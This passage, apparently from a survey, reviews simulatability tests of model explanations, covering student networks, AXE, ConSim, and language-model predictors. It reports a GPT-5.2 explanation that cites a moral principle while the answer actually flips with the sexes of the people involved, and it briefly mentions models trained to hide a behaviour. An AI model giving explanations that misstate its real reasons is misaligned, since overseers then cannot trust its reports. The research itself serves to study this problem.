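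$$\text{gain}=A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}},\qquad \text{normalised gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

The predictor has to match the model's output even where the model is wrong. The gain is the predictor's score with explanations minus its score without them. This subtraction helps when the models differ, because some models are easier to predict than others. Misleading explanations have a negative gain. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the normalised version, which gives the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve.

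### A student that learns from highlighted words

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) call the model being explained the teacher and the program that predicts its answers the student. Their teacher was BERT, a transformer they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each of seven attribution methods highlighted the 10 per cent of words it ranked most important in a review. The student then learned to imitate the teacher using the reviews, the teacher's answers and the highlights.

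Some students learned to direct their attention weights towards the highlighted words, while others learned to mark those words as a second task. No student saw highlights on the test reviews, so an explanation couldn't just pass on the answer. To check this, the researchers included a trivial explanation that highlighted the first 10 per cent of words when the teacher's answer was positive and the next 10 per cent when it was negative. Like the stray oxygen bond, this code would reveal every answer if the student saw it during the test.

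The table shows how often two of the students matched the teacher, as a percentage. The BERT student learned through its attention weights from 2,000 reviews. The other student, a BiLSTM (an older design that reads words in sequence), learned to mark the words in 4,000 reviews.

| Explanation | BERT student | BiLSTM student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 71.1 |
| Random words | 92.4 | 75.8 |
| Trivial code | 88.3 | 77.4 |
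| LIME | 92.6 | 77.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 93.6 | 78.8 |
| Teacher's attention weights | 95.2 | 78.1 |

The BERT student gained 95.2 − 92.6 = 2.6 points from the teacher's attention weights, a normalised gain of 2.6/7.4 = 0.35. It gained nothing from LIME and lost 4.3 points with the trivial code. The BiLSTM gained 7.0 points from the attention weights, but its normalised gain was lower, at 7.0/28.9 = 0.24, so which student benefited more depends on the formula.

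Random words also raised the BiLSTM's accuracy by 4.7 points, and the trivial code raised it by 6.3. Pruthi and colleagues don't mark either gain as statistically significant, but a weak student may benefit from the extra task whatever the highlights contain. The attention weights raised accuracy by only 2.3 points more than random words did.

Attention weights are part of the teacher's own computation, so this experiment compares an arguably built-in explanation with post-hoc explanations of the same model. Attention ranked first with the BERT students, but these students share the teacher's basic design and some of them learned by adjusting their own attention, which may have made this explanation easier to use. When a BiLSTM learned from 2,000 reviews by adjusting its own attention, the teacher's attention weights scored 84.6 per cent and Integrated Gradients 85.5. The rankings of the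 explanations had an average correlation of 0.52 across all pairs of students and learning methods.

The researchers also tried the test on 30 people. Those who had seen random highlights guessed the teacher's answer correctly 75 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for attention and 68 per cent for LIME. None of the differences was significant, so there is no evidence that explanations which help a student network also help people.

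The method works with any explanation that marks words, and Pruthi and colleagues adapted it to explanations that link phrases in a question to phrases in a passage. Explanations that use prototypes or kernel filters would need another way of training the student, which could favour one form of explanation over another.

### AXE: predicting from the top-ranked features

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a simpler predictor called AXE. It accepts only explanations that give each feature in a row of tabular data an importance for one prediction. AXE keeps the few features with the largest importances, finds the rows most similar on those features, and uses the model's outputs for those rows to predict its output for the original row. The score is the share of outputs AXE predicts correctly.

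In one example, four post-hoc methods gave conflicting explanations of why a neural network had predicted diabetes for a patient. With the top four features and five similar rows, SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. Rawal and colleagues conclude that SHAP's explanation was the most useful for predicting what the model does.

AXE uses only real rows of data, so it avoids out-of-distribution inputs. This helped in a test with models that based their decisions on race or sex but were designed to make LIME or SHAP name a harmless feature instead. AXE scored the accurate explanations higher than the misleading ones in all ten cases. Two measures that alter the features' values failed in half of their 20 checks.

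However, a feature can predict a model's output even if the model never uses it. Suppose a table lists each molecule's number of atoms, number of bonds and whether it contains a ring, and a model answers "ring" by comparing the first two columns. If AXE uses only the top feature, an explanation that ranks the ring column first gets a perfect score, although the model doesn't use that column. An explanation that ranks the number of bonds first scores lower, because molecules with the same number of bonds may or may not contain a ring.

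AXE also ignores whether an importance is positive or negative. An explanation in which high glucose lowered the predicted risk of diabetes would score the same as one in which it raised the risk. AXE doesn't subtract the score a predictor would get without an explanation. If a model gives nine rows in ten the same label, even a poor explanation will score highly, so AXE scores for different models aren't directly comparable.

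### ConSim: language models as predictors

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models as predictors to test concept-based explanations of text classifiers. Each concept is a direction in the classifier's internal activity, which the researchers described with the words that activated it most. The explanation also includes each concept's importance for each class. The predictor reads the concepts, usually with some texts and the classifier's answers, and then predicts the classifier's answers for new texts that come without explanations.

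The main experiment covered 24,560 combinations of settings, with GPT-4o-mini as the predictor, and cost about $7. Poché and colleagues ranked the methods by how often each one beat the others in the same setting. Non-negative matrix factorisation came first, followed by sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis. Two other ways of finding concepts ranked below giving no explanation. Matrix factorisation also came first when either of two Gemini models was the predictor. However, matrix factorisation worked only on classifiers specially adapted for it.

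The experiment tested only post-hoc methods. The protocol could also accept concepts built into a classifier, because the predictor needs only a description in words.

Explanations made no clear difference when the predictor had the real class names, and helped only when labels such as "Class_0" replaced them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) found a similar pattern with newer predictors and extended the test to attributions and written reasons. Predictors scored above 70 per cent on several datasets when given only the task and the class names.

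The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so always giving the true label would have scored 50 per cent. A score of 70 per cent requires matching at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors. The same texts may have been difficult for the predictors, which would let them predict many of these errors without knowing anything about the classifier.

This left little for explanations to add. For one set of medical professions, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "Ph.D." and "Professor", while another used "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods scored an average of 71.2 per cent. Explanations helped most on texts labelled with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

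Hiding the class names creates a different shortcut, because an explanation can reveal them. The researchers showed this with an explanation that linked "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier worked, but it beat every real explanation method. They recommend always including such a baseline, along with more of the classifier's errors, several predictors, and tasks that general knowledge can't easily solve.

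### Is a language model's own explanation built in?

Language models can also explain their own answers, and these explanations are built in to the extent that they need no outside tool. But an explanation written after the answer can't have contributed to it, so it isn't fully built in. Reasoning written before the answer, called a chain of thought, can contribute because the model takes it as input when producing the answer. The design doesn't force the model to use this reasoning, though, whereas L2xGNN can pass messages only along the bonds it selects.

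Mayne and colleagues tested whether such explanations at least help predict what the model will do. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions based on real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models then predicted each model's answers for records that differed in at most two details. The explanations improved the predictions for every model, with normalised gains from 11 to 37 per cent.

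Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 answered that a car should hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it answered that the car should swerve.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. Across five families, the models' own explanations gave a gain 1.7 to 4.3 points higher. They see this as evidence that models have special knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent but small. Explanations from other models achieved about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the explanation coming from the model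 it describes.

### Words the model chooses and words an attribution method chooses

A language model can also explain its answer by picking out words from the text, so its explanation has the same form as a set of highlights. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compared the words that models picked with the words that people picked and with the results of two post-hoc methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and Gradient × Input (which multiplies each part of the input by its gradient). The models were versions of Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, all with publicly available weights.

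Brandl and Eberle used a deletion test instead of a predictor. They masked the chosen words in film reviews and in news articles about forced labour, and recorded how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Over the first 5 to 10 per cent of words masked, it fell fastest when the words came from the model's own explanation. They conclude that models can identify words that matter to their decisions.

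However, the comparison with post-hoc methods was uneven. The models and the people had said which words mattered without ranking them, so the researchers searched for the words whose removal had the greatest effect and masked those first. They masked the post-hoc methods' words in order of attribution score. The self-explanations therefore benefited from information about the test's results. When they masked the models' chosen words in random order, the effect was weaker and the sharp early fall disappeared. Applying the same search to the highest-scoring words from each post-hoc method would have been fairer.

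The post-hoc methods often gave high scores to formatting, such as the marker that opens the text. The model may need that marker, but a reader can't learn from it why an article is evidence of forced labour. The models' own choices were more like people's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with people was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for English film reviews but only 0.12 to 0.24 for claims about the climate.

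### The same attribution in different words

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared the two kinds of explanation with a predictor. Three language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage, with or without an explanation of the first answer. A post-hoc method found the sentence or words that most affected an answer, and a fixed template turned the result into text. These are the gains in percentage points, counting only exact matches:

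| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Attribution: top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Attribution: top sentence and its top words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Model's explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution: rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Attribution: top words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

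Whether attribution or self-explanation scores higher depends on which version of each the researcher chooses. For Llama, the gain from attribution ranged from −0.3 to 16.9 points. Adding the top words to the top sentence roughly halved the gain, even though the predictor, GPT-5-mini, still had the sentence. The score therefore depends on how the predictor uses an explanation as well as on what the explanation contains.

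Part of the gain from reasoning comes from information about the task. Llama's reasoning helped the predictor by 24.0 points for predicting Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18.2 points for predicting the other two models' answers. In one example, the second question was about when a certain office was founded. It was already clear from the reasoning that the passage didn't mention that office, which practically gave the predictor the answer.

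*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, found no advantage for reasoning written before the answer over explanations written afterwards. It used yes/no questions that required general knowledge. With a weaker predictor, the average gain was 30.2 points for reasoning and 31.5 for explanations written afterwards. With a stronger predictor, the gains were about half as large, at 14.9 and 15.6, because it already did better than the weaker one without explanations and had less to gain from them.

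Hong and Roth also trained student models on the explanations, following Pruthi and colleagues. Reasoning was the only kind of explanation that consistently helped the students. For the attribution templates, the students' gains correlated weakly or negatively with GPT-5-mini's. Each correlation used only six pairs of scores, from three models and two measures, so the disagreement is uncertain. Still, a predictor that reads an explanation once may need different information from a student that learns from many.

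### Predicting unexpected behaviour

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that would be harder to predict from general knowledge. They collected unexpected responses to real users' prompts, edited the prompts and ran the model again. In one case, a Gemma model misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

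The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the model's behaviour. It could also use one of three post-hoc tools that describe a model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested, and predictors from OpenAI and Google gave similar results. The tools changed some predictions, but introduced about as many errors as they corrected. One tool's descriptions explicitly linked the edited detail to the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had changed the behaviour.

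The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to behave in a particular way and hide it, so these results don't show that the tools are useless in general. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompts. Training models to write open-ended explanations produced weaker, mixed results.

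The tools could read a model's activity but couldn't change its activity or its input, because otherwise the predictor could have found the answer by running the experiment itself. This rule is sensible, but applying it to all explainers would exclude LIME and SubgraphX, which work by altering the input. If those methods were allowed, an explanation could include the result of the same edit the predictor is tested on. A comparison with built-in explanations would therefore have to keep the test edits separate from the ones a post-hoc method uses.
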